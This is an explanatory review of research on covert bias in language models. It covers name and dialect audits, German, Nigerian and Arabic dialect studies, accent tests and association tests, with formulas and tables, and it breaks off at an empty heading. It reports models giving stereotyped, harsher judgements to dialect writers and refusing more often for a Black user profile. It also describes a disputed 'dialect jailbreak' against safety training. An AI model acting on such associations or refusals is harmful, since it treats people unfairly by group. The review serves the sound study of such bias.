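# Covert bias in language models: evidence from names, hobbies, dialects and other indirect markers of group membership

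## Indirect markers of group membership and how bias against them is measured

Covert bias in a language model is a difference in the model's output caused by a hint about someone's group, when everything relevant to the task is the same. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Companies train the larger models further to work as assistants, which people use for tasks ranging from writing lesson plans to screening job applicants. The texts these assistants receive seldom contain an overt label, which states a person's group, such as "a Black woman" or "a gay man". Much more often, the texts contain a covert marker, a detail from which a reader could guess the group.

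A first name can be a covert marker, since many American readers would take Lakisha Washington to be Black and Emily Walsh to be white. A hobby can be one too. If an applicant in Chicago lists cricket, a reader might guess that the applicant's family is from South Asia. Belonging to a high school's gay-straight alliance or speaking Spanish at home can also suggest group membership. Dialect is another marker. Someone who writes "he be working late" to mean that he usually works late is using the grammar of African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak.

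An indirect marker changes the probability that someone belongs to a group, but it does not prove membership. Straight students join gay-straight alliances, and some Black women are called Emily. Some markers are much stronger evidence than others. A marker may also carry information that has nothing to do with the group. Spanish is a qualification for some jobs, for example, and a model that prefers a Spanish speaker for one of them is not showing bias. This is why the definition of covert bias requires that everything relevant to the task stay the same. The definition includes bias that favours a group as well as bias that harms it.

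In the best-known study of dialect, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found that language models associated people who wrote in African American English (AAE) with harsh stereotypes. Most of the same models produced positive adjectives when the prompt explicitly named Black people. The researchers took the word "covert" from sociologists who study racism that avoids any mention of race. Here the word describes only the marker, not any motive.

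### Two methods older than language models

People who differ in race or sexuality usually differ in other ways too, such as schooling or where they live, so simply comparing how two groups fare cannot isolate the effect of group membership. Sociolinguists and labour economists each got around this problem by keeping the person constant and changing the marker.

Sociolinguists measure this kind of bias with the matched guise test, developed by Wallace Lambert and colleagues in 1960. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers on traits such as intelligence. In the strictest form, one person records both versions, so a difference in the ratings cannot be due to a difference in voice. Other versions use different speakers, which makes the speech more natural but gives researchers less control over differences between voices.

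Labour economists measure bias with the correspondence audit, in which researchers submit applications that are identical, or equivalent on average, apart from a marker, and compare employers' decisions. The usual measure is the callback gap, the difference between two groups in the share of applications that employers advance, in percentage points. British researchers were already running such tests around 1970. Written applications avoid two problems with a rival design that sent pairs of actors to job interviews, in which the actors still differed after training and knew the purpose of the experiment.

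*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) is the audit that later work copies most. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. Each advertisement typically received two stronger and two weaker résumés, with a white-sounding name on one of each pair and a Black-sounding name on the other. Applicants with white-sounding names got a callback for about every 10 résumés, and applicants with Black-sounding names for about every 15. Both rates were low, and the gap between them was roughly 3.2 percentage points. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience did. Better credentials helped applicants with Black-sounding names less, so the gap was wider among the stronger résumés.

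Bertrand and Mullainathan used Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 to find names much more frequent in one racial group than in the other, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each name to check that the public associated it with the same group. They also considered signalling race through membership of a minority organisation, but decided against it because such affiliations "may especially convey more than race". The same problem could arise in any experiment that uses clubs or hobbies, and also with names, which can suggest social class. They compared callbacks with the education of mothers who had chosen each name, found little relationship, and concluded that class probably did not explain the result.

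Nearly two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran the same kind of experiment on a much larger scale. They applied for entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies, with up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. They planned to send four pairs of applications to each job, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other, and sent 83,643 applications in total. Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the white-named applicants within 30 days and 23.0 percent of the Black-named ones. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

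Two further checks in that experiment are models of good design. Kline and colleagues tested whether individual first names mattered within a group, such as whether Ebony did better than Latoya, and found no reliable sign that they did. This suggests that employers were reacting to what the names had in common. From the second round on, they also listed an LGBTQ high-school club on a tenth of the résumés and a political or academic club on another tenth, which let them separate the effect of the group from the effect of listing any club. The LGBTQ club made no significant difference on average, although white applicants who listed it fared worse.

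Later papers give the racial gap in this experiment as either 2.1 or 1.6 percentage points. The main result is 2.1 points, which is the difference in the chance of contact within 30 days, pooled over all the applications and adjusted for region, timing and the other details that varied between résumés. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), an audit of 14 language models, gives 1.6 points and describes it as the gap within employers, after adjusting for employer and occupation.

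That description seems inconsistent with the study's design. Both applications in a pair went to the same vacancy, so the 2.1-point gap already compares applicants to the same employer, and a further adjustment for employer should hardly change it. Kline and colleagues do report two figures near 1.6, but they measure other quantities. One (1.60) is the gap for a baseline applicant, a man of 40 or under with no club, pronouns or associate degree on his résumé, in a regression that lets the racial gap vary with those traits. The other (1.64) is the average gap across firms implied by a statistical model of how companies differ. The 2.1-point gap is the better benchmark for a language model, because the model's callback gap also pools all its decisions.

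Audits are easy to adapt to language models. Kline and colleagues had to leave a day or two between pairs so that employers would not notice the experiment. A model that reads each application in a fresh session has no memory of earlier ones, so a researcher can run thousands of pairs in an afternoon. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical audit of six model families, traces the method to labour economics and notes that researchers have since extended it from names to dialect and the prose of résumés.

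Tests on models are less realistic than tests on employers, because an employer who phones an applicant is making a business decision, whereas a model that says "yes" is answering a question the researcher worded. That wording can affect the results a lot. The same paper cites a preregistered replication by Vohra and Ravikiran in which the choice between rating and ranking applicants mattered about as much as the names did. Results also don't reliably carry over from one model to the next. Gao and colleagues found a gap in favour of white-sounding names in a 2023 model, but either no gap or the reverse in every later one.

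### The dialect study and its score

Researchers had already gathered considerable evidence on how people treat speakers of AAE before Hofmann and colleagues studied language models. In one experiment, landlords in mostly white areas were less willing to offer appointments to callers who sounded Black or Chicano. In another, listeners judged a Black speaker to be more criminal and less trustworthy when the speaker gave an alibi in AAE rather than standard American English. Language models learn from web text, which often expresses the same attitudes, including through parodies of the dialect.

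To look for these attitudes in models, they devised matched guise probing, which gives a model the same content in two language varieties and compares its output about the speakers. They mainly used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet about bad dreams ends "they be feelin too real", and its translation ends "they feel too real". The researchers placed each version in a prompt of the form *A person who says "…" tends to be* and measured the probability the model gave to various adjectives as the next word. No prompt mentioned race. Because small changes in wording can shift a model's predictions considerably, they averaged the results over several prompts.

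They tested twelve model versions: four sizes of GPT-2, two of RoBERTa, four of T5, and one version each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained with human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to steer its later behaviour.

The association score for an adjective is the mean log ratio of its probability after the two versions of each text:

score = (1/n) × Σ log [ p(adjective | AAE version) / p(adjective | standard version) ]

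Here n is the number of pairs and Σ means that one adds up the log ratios over all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only three pairs and the adjective is "lazy":

| Pair | Probability after AAE version | Probability after standard version | Ratio | Natural log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 1.5 | 0.41 |

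The three logs add up to 1.10, so their average is 0.37. A positive score means that the model links the adjective more with AAE than with the standard variety, and a negative score means the reverse. Undoing the logarithm turns 0.37 into a ratio of about 1.44, so "lazy" is typically 44 percent more probable after the AAE version. Using logs makes a doubling in one pair and a halving in another cancel exactly. The score also does not depend on how common the adjective is in general, since that affects the top and bottom of the ratio equally.

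Matched pairs isolate grammar and spelling, but people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things. Hofmann and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with 2,000 unpaired tweets in each variety. For these tweets, they added up an adjective's probabilities across each variety, then took the log ratio of the two totals. The paired and unpaired tests gave broadly the same results, so the published figures combine them.

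### Stereotypes, jobs and verdicts

The adjectives came from a series of American studies that began in 1933, with later rounds in 1951, 1969 and 2012. Participants picked from a list the five words that best described an ethnic group. Hofmann and colleagues could therefore compare a model's stereotypes with human stereotypes recorded over nearly eighty years.

The five words that GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with AAE included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also in the human top five in 1933 and 1951. GPT-4's top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". On a measure of agreement where 1 is a perfect match and chance gives about 0.16, GPT-3.5 scored 0.47 against the 1933 answers and 0.23 against those of 2012, which was no longer distinguishable from chance. The other models' agreement also fell over time, but the researchers had to leave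 out GPT-4 because OpenAI did not give access to all the probabilities. The models' associations with AAE were less favourable than even the human answers of 1933, according to crowd ratings of each word.

When the prompt used the overt label "Black" in place of a tweet, GPT-4's top words changed to "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-3.5 also gave answers more favourable than any human sample on record. GPT-2, the oldest design in the set, was the exception, with "dirty" and "suspicious" at the top of its list for the overt label as well.

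Hofmann and colleagues report further tests of whether the models were simply marking down informal or careless writing. Neither a general bias against dialects nor one against departures from standard English adequately explained the stereotypes. Single features of AAE were enough to evoke them, including the habitual "be", "finna" for something about to happen, and the missing "is" or "are". Some features had much stronger effects than others, and texts with more AAE features drew stronger stereotypes.

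They then had the models make decisions about the writers of the tweets. In the employment test, the models matched the writers to occupations. The average score across 84 occupations was slightly negative (−0.046), meaning the models were a little less likely to link a writer of AAE with any job. The occupations with the weakest link to AAE mostly require a degree, such as professor, psychologist and economist. Those with the strongest link included cook, soldier and guard, along with several in music and entertainment. Occupations more strongly linked to AAE tended to have lower prestige in a US survey, though the strength of the link explained only about a fifth of the variation in prestige.

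In the court test, a tweet served as the defendant's statement and was the only evidence. The models convicted in 68.7 percent of cases when the statement was in African American English (AAE) and in 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life in 27.7 percent of cases with AAE and 22.8 percent with standard English. Death sentences were more common with AAE for every model except T5, whose base version showed the reverse.

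These effects are large, but they come from an extreme set-up. The models had to choose between two outcomes based only on tweets that had no connection with any crime. With a full case file or a complete résumé, dialect would be one detail among many and might count for less. The experiment shows that dialect alone can affect a decision, but it gives little indication of how large the effect would be in practice.

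### What human feedback changed

Hofmann and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training removes covert bias by comparing GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which, unlike GPT-3, was trained with human feedback. They rated the top five adjectives on a scale from −2 (very unfavourable) to 2 (very favourable).

| Prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt label ("Black") | −0.22 | 1.05 |
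| Covert marker (AAE text) | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The overt associations improved sharply, but the small change in the covert ones was not statistically significant. The gap between them therefore more than doubled, from 0.9 to 2.1. Larger models predicted AAE text better than smaller models and showed weaker overt stereotypes, but they showed stronger covert stereotypes.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to hide their racism, but they found only that one kind of response changed and another did not. This would also happen if the human raters had never come across the dialect case. The evidence also comes from only one pair of models, and two commercial releases may differ in more than a single training step. The test for a change in the covert score had few observations (16 degrees of freedom), so it could have missed a modest improvement. The newest model in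 the study was a GPT-4 version from June 2023, several generations behind the assistants of late 2026.

### A special case or a general response

The dialect result has two possible explanations. AAE may be a special case, because teachers and employers have long looked down on the dialect itself, apart from their views of Black people, and because dialect runs through a whole text while a name takes up only two words. Or the result may be an instance of a general pattern in which any detail that points to a stigmatised group evokes stereotypes of that group, and dialect is just the detail researchers examined first.

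Some of the findings fit both readings. If the models responded to the dialect itself, texts with more AAE features should produce stronger stereotypes, and they did. The general reading predicts the same result, because more features also make it more likely that the writer is Black. The contrast with overt labels is harder to explain on the general reading. If a model only inferred that the writer was Black and then responded as it does to the word "Black", the covert results should have been as favorable as the overt ones. The general reading therefore needs the further assumption that training softened the response to the label but left the response to indirect hints largely unchanged.

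Tests with other markers can distinguish the two readings. The general reading gains support if a Black-sounding name or membership in a mostly Black club leads the same model to produce the same adjectives as African American English does, and shifts its decisions in the same direction. The effect should be larger for markers that predict group membership more strongly, and small for comparable markers that don't predict it, such as membership in an academic club. Similar results for markers associated with Latino or gay people would extend the evidence beyond Black Americans.

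The view that dialect is a special case gains support if names, hobbies and clubs have no effect, or a favourable one, in a model that still marks down AAE. It would gain more if the penalty remained when the prompt identified the writer as white. Alternatively, each marker may bring its own associations (a name suggests class, a club suggests politics), and the effects may follow no common pattern. The comparison has to use the same model for every marker, because comparing a dialect result from 2023 with a name result from 2026 would confuse the effect of the marker with the effect of the model's age.

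## Tests with other dialects and accents

German dialects can be used to test whether language models are also biased against dialects whose speakers are mostly white, or whether African American English (AAE) is a special case. They suit this test because the stereotypes about them concern region and education. Germans tend to picture dialect speakers as rural and, for some dialects, as friendly but poorly educated. Dialect speakers also tend to earn less than speakers of standard German and do worse in hiring.

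### Seven German dialects

Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, took 50 Wikipedia articles in each of seven dialects, including Bavarian, Alemannic and Low German. They paired each article with a standard German translation that a native speaker had checked. They tested nine open models and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

Every prompt introduced two people, Writer A and Writer B. In one version, the model saw a passage by each, one in dialect and one in standard German. In the other, it was told only that one person writes in standard German and the other in a dialect such as Alemannic. The model then did one of two tasks. In the association task, it assigned each of ten adjectives to A or B. In the decision task, it wrote a short profile of each writer and made a recommendation, such as which writer should visit a career-fair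 stall hiring psychiatrists and which should visit one hiring farmworkers.

The bias score runs from −1 to 1. Zero means no pattern, and 1 means that every answer follows the stereotype. Given the passages, GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for "uneducated" in the association task, which uses adjectives, and 0.91 in the decision task, where more than 95 percent of its decisions followed the stereotype. Each task produced 120 results, from ten models, six traits and two versions of the prompt. All but 7 results differed reliably from zero in the association task, and all but 3 did in the decision task.

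Friendliness, the only favourable trait in the human stereotype, was the one trait on which the models differed from people. In most of the significant association results, they linked the dialect writer with being unfriendly, but in the decision task they matched the human stereotype. Larger models were usually more biased than smaller ones from the same family, as Hofmann and colleagues had found for covert stereotypes about AAE.

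So the dialect effect doesn't depend on race. The scores make the effect look larger than it is, though, because the model had to choose between two writers. A model with a slight but consistent lean towards the stereotype could score 1.0, just like a model with a strong one.

### Rating texts alone and side by side

Dialect bias can also grow stronger when a model rates texts side by side. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) reused the 2,019 tweet pairs from the original dialect study. They asked three models (Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini) to rate each tweet from 1 to 5 on six traits and their opposites, such as intelligence and stupidity. The models rated the tweets under four conditions: one at a time or in pairs, with the dialect either named in the prompt or not.

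The researchers report the gaps as Cohen's *d*, the average difference between the two versions divided by the standard deviation of those differences. In an invented example, if the AAE version scores 0.3 points lower on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, *d* is 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. A tiny gap that recurs in nearly every pair can give a large *d*, so *d* reflects the gap's consistency more than its size in points.

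When the models rated unlabelled tweets one at a time, they favoured the standard version on almost every trait, mostly with small to medium effects. The effect size (*d*) was between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulation in all three models, and below 0.2 for determination.

Rating the tweets side by side widened most of the gaps. DeepSeek-V3's average effect grew by about half, and its effects became large for every trait except determination. This makes sense because when two tweets mean the same thing, dialect is almost the only basis for scoring them differently. The result matters for hiring, since employers who use a model to shortlist applicants are asking it to compare them. In further tests on other versions of Llama, however, side-by-side rating did not consistently widen the gaps for unlabelled tweets.

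Naming the dialect made DeepSeek-V3 and Llama somewhat less biased when they rated tweets one at a time, but it made DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini more biased when they rated tweets in pairs. Bui and colleagues found a more consistent pattern in German, where naming the dialect usually produced more bias than showing text written in it. In the decision task, 52 of 60 comparisons between the two versions showed a significant difference, and the label had the stronger effect in 88 percent of those.

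Both results seem to contradict Hofmann and colleagues, whose models mostly gave favourable answers to an overt label, but the type of label may explain the difference. Theirs was "Black", whereas these labels name a way of writing. Developers have put much effort into stopping models from insulting racial groups and probably far less into stopping them from insulting people who write in Alemannic, so a model could easily have learned to be careful with one kind of label and not the other.

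### The register objection

The main difficulty with all these tests is that a dialect changes the text itself. It can also change the register, which is the style that suits a situation, such as casual for a message to a friend or formal for a job application. A tweet with "finna" and a missing "is" belongs to AAE, but it also reads as casual. A model that rates it as less articulate may be responding to the casual register, as it would in anyone's tweet, without guessing the writer's race.

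Kondapally and colleagues' ratings partly fit this explanation. Their prompts asked about the tweet's content, not its author. The gaps were largest for articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, which are close to descriptions of style, and smallest for determination, which has little to do with style. If the models had mainly been applying the old stereotype of Black people as lazy, determination should have shown a larger gap. The standard versions may also differ in more than dialect, because crowd workers translated them from real tweets and may have tidied them up as well.

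Differences in formality can't easily explain all the results, since the models also rated tweets in African American English as more aggressive and less intelligent. But ratings of articulateness alone are weak evidence of prejudice against a group.

The German study is less open to the objection. Its texts were encyclopaedia articles, so the dialect versions weren't chatty in the way that tweets are. Bui and colleagues also made a damaged copy of each standard text by altering about half of its words, either with typos or by deleting, inserting or swapping whole words. If the bias were only a reaction to faulty German, the damaged copies should have done as badly as the dialect. For every trait except friendliness, all the models showed more bias against the dialect than against the damaged copies. The difference was significant in every model for "rural" and for "careless", even though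 typos would be expected to make a writer look careless.

The dialect texts may have departed further from standard German than the randomly damaged texts used as a control, because the sample includes Low German and two Frisian varieties, which are so different from standard German that many linguists class them as separate languages. Random damage also doesn't reproduce a style of German that people use in particular settings. Casual standard German with no regional features would be a fairer control.

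The result for "rural" is harder to explain by informal style, since nothing in an informal style suggests open fields. When a model recommends a house near open fields to the dialect writer and one among skyscrapers to the other, it is associating the dialect with where its speakers live. This is good evidence that the model has inferred something about the writer's group, but poor evidence of hostility. The association may be accurate on average, since dialect speakers are more common outside the cities.

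When the prompt names the dialect but shows no text, the register of the writing can't explain the result. The models still linked the dialect writer with the negative traits, so they do associate stereotypes with such people. The same stereotypes likely affect the results when the model sees only a passage, since the two versions gave similar results, but this doesn't prove it.

A model may not need to recognise a particular dialect to show bias against its speakers. The bias was much the same for all seven German dialects, which suggests that the models respond more to the broad category of "dialect speaker" than to Bavarians or Frisians in particular. In *DialectLLM*, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) report that models often misidentify varieties of English other than standard American and still produce stereotyped responses for their speakers.

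### Separating race from prestige

Most studies of AAE compare it only with standard American English. Readers associate the two with different races, but they also differ in prestige, so a penalty for AAE could reflect either race or prestige. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University added two varieties from Nigeria to separate these effects. Their study won the best paper award at a 2026 conference on AI, ethics and society, and Dalhousie News describes it in *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026).

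Researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in standard American English, AAE, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open models evaluated the sentences in three increasingly close housing situations, with the writer as a tenant, a neighbour and a roommate. The researchers measured how strongly the models relied on adjectives such as "reliable" and "trustworthy" or "shady" and "corrupt", and collected more than half a million scores. They found that the models attach different stereotypes to different dialects.

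Including Nigerian varieties makes the design more informative than a two-way comparison, because it helps separate bias against race from bias against style. Nigerian Standard English is a formal variety whose speakers are nearly all Black. If models penalise presumed race, they should rate its speakers lower than speakers of standard American English. If they penalise low prestige or casual style, they should rate those two groups about equally and rate speakers of Nigerian Pidgin and AAE lower. The adjectives also help distinguish these explanations, since "corrupt" is a judgement of character and has little to do with how someone writes.

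Orji argues that because the four versions mean the same thing, any difference in the response must come from the dialect. That is true, but casual style is part of what separates AAE and Pidgin from the two standard varieties, so matching the meaning does not show whether the model is reacting to that style. The Nigerian varieties suggest a nationality as well as a race. The set also has no low-prestige variety that readers associate with white speakers, such as Appalachian English. The German results suggest that models would treat speakers of such a variety worse too, although those results come from another language and other tasks.

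### A preference for familiar forms

A simpler possible explanation for a model favouring one dialect over another is that low-prestige dialects are scarce in writing. The model could assign their forms low probabilities just because they were rare in its training data.

Egyptian Arabic is useful here because two of its colloquial dialects differ in prestige. Cairene, the dialect of educated people in the capital, has high prestige. Sa'idi, the second most spoken dialect in Egypt, is stereotyped as rural and uneducated. In *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) took Sa'idi sentences and replaced features, usually one per sentence, with their Cairene equivalents. They then compared the probabilities that five models assigned to the two versions. A third version, with a meaningless form in the same place, tested whether the models treated Sa'idi as a mistake.

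Across the 134 sets of sentences, four models ranked the Cairene version first about 80 percent of the time. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, did so about half the time. When the Cairene version came first, the Sa'idi version ranked above the meaningless one in about 90 percent of cases. The models therefore distinguished Sa'idi from meaningless text but still ranked it below Cairene. Neither dialect is the formal standard, so a general preference for formal writing is unlikely to explain the ranking.

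However, these probabilities don't measure bias against people. A model can assign a low probability to a verb form without associating negative traits with those who use it. Hofmann and colleagues' association score avoids this problem because it is based on adjectives that describe the writer.

In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026) found a similar preference in six models trained to follow instructions. Even after a passage in AAE, the models preferred continuations in standard American English. A model with this tendency may respond worse to people who write in dialect, regardless of what traits it associates with them.

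Losses in accuracy are mostly small. Eida and colleagues tested three of their models on Arabic exam questions. Changing one feature from Cairene to Sa'idi usually lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, and changing two or more lowered it by about one to four. One model, NileChat, often answered inconsistently across the two dialects. Of the questions it answered correctly in Cairene, it got 30 to 35 percent wrong in Sa'idi, and of those it answered correctly in Sa'idi, it got 28 to 32 percent wrong in Cairene. The first figure therefore mostly reflects inconsistency rather than a penalty for Sa'idi.

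Software that detects disinformation has a similar weakness. *DIA-HARM* (2026), which covers 50 English dialects and 16 detectors, reports that dialect in human-written text lowered the F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, by 1.4 to 3.6 percent. Even a small loss can be unfair to people who write in these dialects, but it isn't evidence of a stereotype about them in the model.

### Writing in dialect and stating an identity

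In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) compared dialect with stated identity on an ordinary writing task. They had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B complete the same 2,219 sentence fragments from Wikipedia, about gender, race, religion and politics, in six conditions. In three, the prompt introduced the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man who works as a sales executive. In the other three, it gave no profile, and the instruction was in AAE, Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore) or standard English.

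Qwen never refused, but Gemma sometimes avoided the task, usually by treating the fragment as incomplete and asking for the full prompt. The researchers call such replies soft refusals. They were far more common than outright refusals, which numbered only 38.

| Prompt | Soft refusals | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Black profile | 630 | 29% |
| White or Singaporean profile (average of the two) | 424 | 19% |
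| No profile, AAE | 116 | 5% |
| No profile, standard English | 95 | 4% |
| No profile, Singlish | 16 | under 1% |

Haq and Saldías describe a "dialect jailbreak", in which writing in dialect bypasses a model's safety training. But in their results, standard English without a profile drew slightly fewer soft refusals than AAE did, so the large drop for AAE came from leaving out the profile rather than from the dialect. Only Singlish drew clearly fewer soft refusals than the standard English control. The researchers used a single instruction for each dialect, so a quirk of its wording could explain the Singlish result.

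The stated profile had a much larger effect. After adjustment for the difficulty of each fragment, a Black profile raised the chance of refusal by 7.5 percentage points over a white one. This is bias in response to an overt label, which safety training is supposed to have reduced.

Dialect made little difference on the other measures. Completions were slightly more negative in tone than in the white comparison condition, by 0.006 after AAE and 0.016 after Singlish, on a measure derived from probabilities between 0 and 1. Finishing a sentence from Wikipedia involves little judgment of the user, and one line of dialect is a weak hint about who the user is. The tests that found strong effects of dialect asked the model to assess the writer or the writing.

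Bias can also appear in how a model replies, even when it isn't asked to assess anyone. Eida and colleagues describe an earlier study by Eve Fleisig and colleagues in which native speakers of ten varieties of English evaluated responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models often used demeaning or stereotyped language when they answered prompts in varieties other than standard American and British English, and their imitations of a dialect could come across as mockery.

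### Accents in speech

Some newer models accept audio directly, so researchers can change a speaker's accent while keeping the words and grammar the same. This removes the part of the register objection that concerns wording. However, a model may misrecognize words spoken in an unfamiliar accent, so a worse reply may reflect that error rather than a stereotype.

*VIBE* (2026) uses recordings of real speakers to measure how much a model's responses change with the speaker's accent. In a check with a second set of recordings, from 24 speakers, responses changed most when the models gave advice (8.25 on the benchmark's scale) and least when they reviewed job candidates (1.97). The models ranked in roughly the same order of bias on both sets of recordings (rank correlation 0.76). The benchmark measures how much responses differ, not which accent benefits, so a high score does not necessarily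 mean that a model gave worse responses to speakers with low-prestige accents.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) tested three speech models on speakers with six English accents and had another language model judge the replies. Replies to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6 percent of their head-to-head comparisons and lost overall to the replies for every other accent. The gap in helpfulness between the best- and worst-served accents was 0.59 points in one speech model and 0.14 in another. But when the judge instead picked the best and worst reply from a group, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. An effect that depends this much on the scoring method is probably small. Any bias didn't take the form of rudeness, since 88 percent of the comparisons for respectfulness were ties.

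*VoiceBBQ* (2025), a spoken test of social stereotypes, compares two prestigious accents, American and British, in two models and finds mostly small differences. One large difference appeared on questions that combined race with social class and contained enough information to settle the answer. LLaMA-Omni answered 39 percent of these correctly with American voices and 63 percent with British ones. Because both accents carry little stigma, this gap suggests that a single large accent effect should not be taken as evidence of prejudice.

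Kim, Yoo and colleagues, in *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, kept the sound constant too. They paired identical recordings of native speakers with different faces, in English and Korean settings, and had models evaluate the speakers' proficiency. Because the recordings were identical, neither register nor mishearing can explain a difference in ratings between faces. The researchers report a cultural asymmetry between the two settings. But a face is a much more direct sign of race than an accent, so a model that responds to faces may not respond to accents the same way.

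## What models associate with names

Changing a name in a text, such as Emily to Lakisha, alters only one or two words and leaves the grammar, spelling and style the same. This avoids the main difficulty with the dialect tests, which was that a model might be responding to casual English. But a name is a much weaker hint of group membership than a passage of dialect. The simplest way to look for its effect is to ask a model to pair, rate or describe people without deciding on a job or a verdict.

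Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, built the GlobalBias dataset, an early large test of what models associate with names. They combined 400 first names from 40 groups, such as Japanese women or Arab men, with 730 descriptions in three sentence patterns, which makes 876,000 sentences. They measured each sentence's perplexity, which is low when a model gives the wording a high probability. Low perplexity for a sentence that pairs a Chinese woman's name with "good at math" means the pairing is ordinary for the model. The researchers adjusted for rare names, which make any sentence less probable.

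In Llama 3 8B, 147 of the 730 descriptions were associated with at least one group at the 1 percent significance level. This is weak evidence, because each description was tested against 40 groups, and chance alone would link about a third of the descriptions to some group. Stronger evidence comes from a check against 44 stereotypes collected from people in earlier research. Llama 3's scores picked the stereotyped group out of four for half of them, compared with a quarter expected from guessing. GlobalBias has no set of African American names, so its results can't be compared with the dialect results. Siddique and colleagues also had models invent characters from a first name alone. For Kazuyo, Claude 3 Opus produced a petite librarian who enjoys origami, tea ceremonies and bonsai gardening.

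### The word association test

Psychologists measure associations in people with the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Participants sort words or faces by pressing one of two keys. In one round, one key is for white faces and pleasant words, and the other is for Black faces and unpleasant words. In another round, the pairings are swapped. Most people respond faster when the pairings match a common stereotype.

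Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, adapted the test for models by replacing speed with choice. They took two labels, such as "girl" and "boy", and two equally long lists of words, such as humanities and science subjects. They shuffled the words together and asked the model to write one of the labels after each. The score compares what each label received:

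score = (humanities words given to "girl" / all words given to "girl") + (science words given to "boy" / all words given to "boy") − 1

It runs from −1, the reverse of the stereotype, to 1, where every word follows it. In one answer, GPT-4 sorted 14 subjects like this:

| Label | Humanities | Science | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Boy | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. (Bai and colleagues' own example of a mild bias divides by the length of each list instead, and gives 0.29 where their formula gives 0.35. The two methods agree when both labels receive the same number of words.)

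They gave the test to eight models from 2023 and 2024, all trained with human feedback. GPT-4 had looked almost unbiased on ordinary benchmarks. On BBQ, a widely used set of questions about stereotypes, it correctly answered that it lacked the information in 98 percent of the cases where it did. The association test gave a different picture. These are the average scores across models in the main round:

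| Category | Average scores |
|---|---|
| Race, with colour words as labels | light/dark 0.78; black/white with pleasant and unpleasant words 0.71, with guilt 0.49, with weapons 0.49 |
| Race, with names as labels | Black −0.03; Hispanic −0.02; Asian −0.03; Arab or Muslim −0.11 |
| Gender | career 0.36; science 0.30; power 0.26 |
| Sexual orientation | −0.12 (in favour of gay people) |
| Religion | Islam 0.20; Judaism 0.13; Buddhism 0.05 |
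| Health and age | disability 0.63; old age 0.42; mental illness 0.18; unhealthy food 0.11; weight 0.08 |

Psychologists call such results implicit bias. Here, "implicit" describes how the models are questioned, as most of the group labels are overt, like "disabled" or "gay". Only the tests that used names are relevant to covert markers, and they show almost no evidence of racial bias. In a small pilot, GPT-4 scored 0.32 for Black names and 0.89 for Hispanic names, but both scores fell to zero in the larger round. Its score for Arab names was −1 with one wording of the instruction and 0.21 with another.

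Some of the surnames were weak markers, since Johnson and Carter are common among both Black and white Americans. But Garcia and Wang are much clearer markers, and they made no difference either. First names did carry gender stereotypes, since some of the gender tests used pairs like Julia and Ben.

The high scores for race may reflect ordinary associations with colour words rather than racial bias. The sample prompts that Bai and colleagues published don't specify that "black" and "white" refer to people, and the test of skin tone offers only the words "light" and "dark". English speakers call a sad mood dark and wear black at funerals. A model that writes "dark" after "grief" may be following that usage, and its answer doesn't show whether skin colour played a part. This could explain why scores were high for colour words and close to zero for surnames. It doesn't apply to the results for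 gender, age or disability.

An average score near zero can also come from lopsided answers that cancel out. In one published example, the model gave every pleasant word to Kim and every unpleasant one to Fraser. Claude 3 Opus's scores for names varied so much between trials that most of its answers must have been close to 1 or −1. The obvious way to do the task is to sort the words by pleasantness, and then even a very slight preference for one name, or the order of the labels, can determine which name gets the pleasant words. A slight but consistent preference can therefore produce a score of 1, as in the German dialect tests.

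### Counting the steps before an answer

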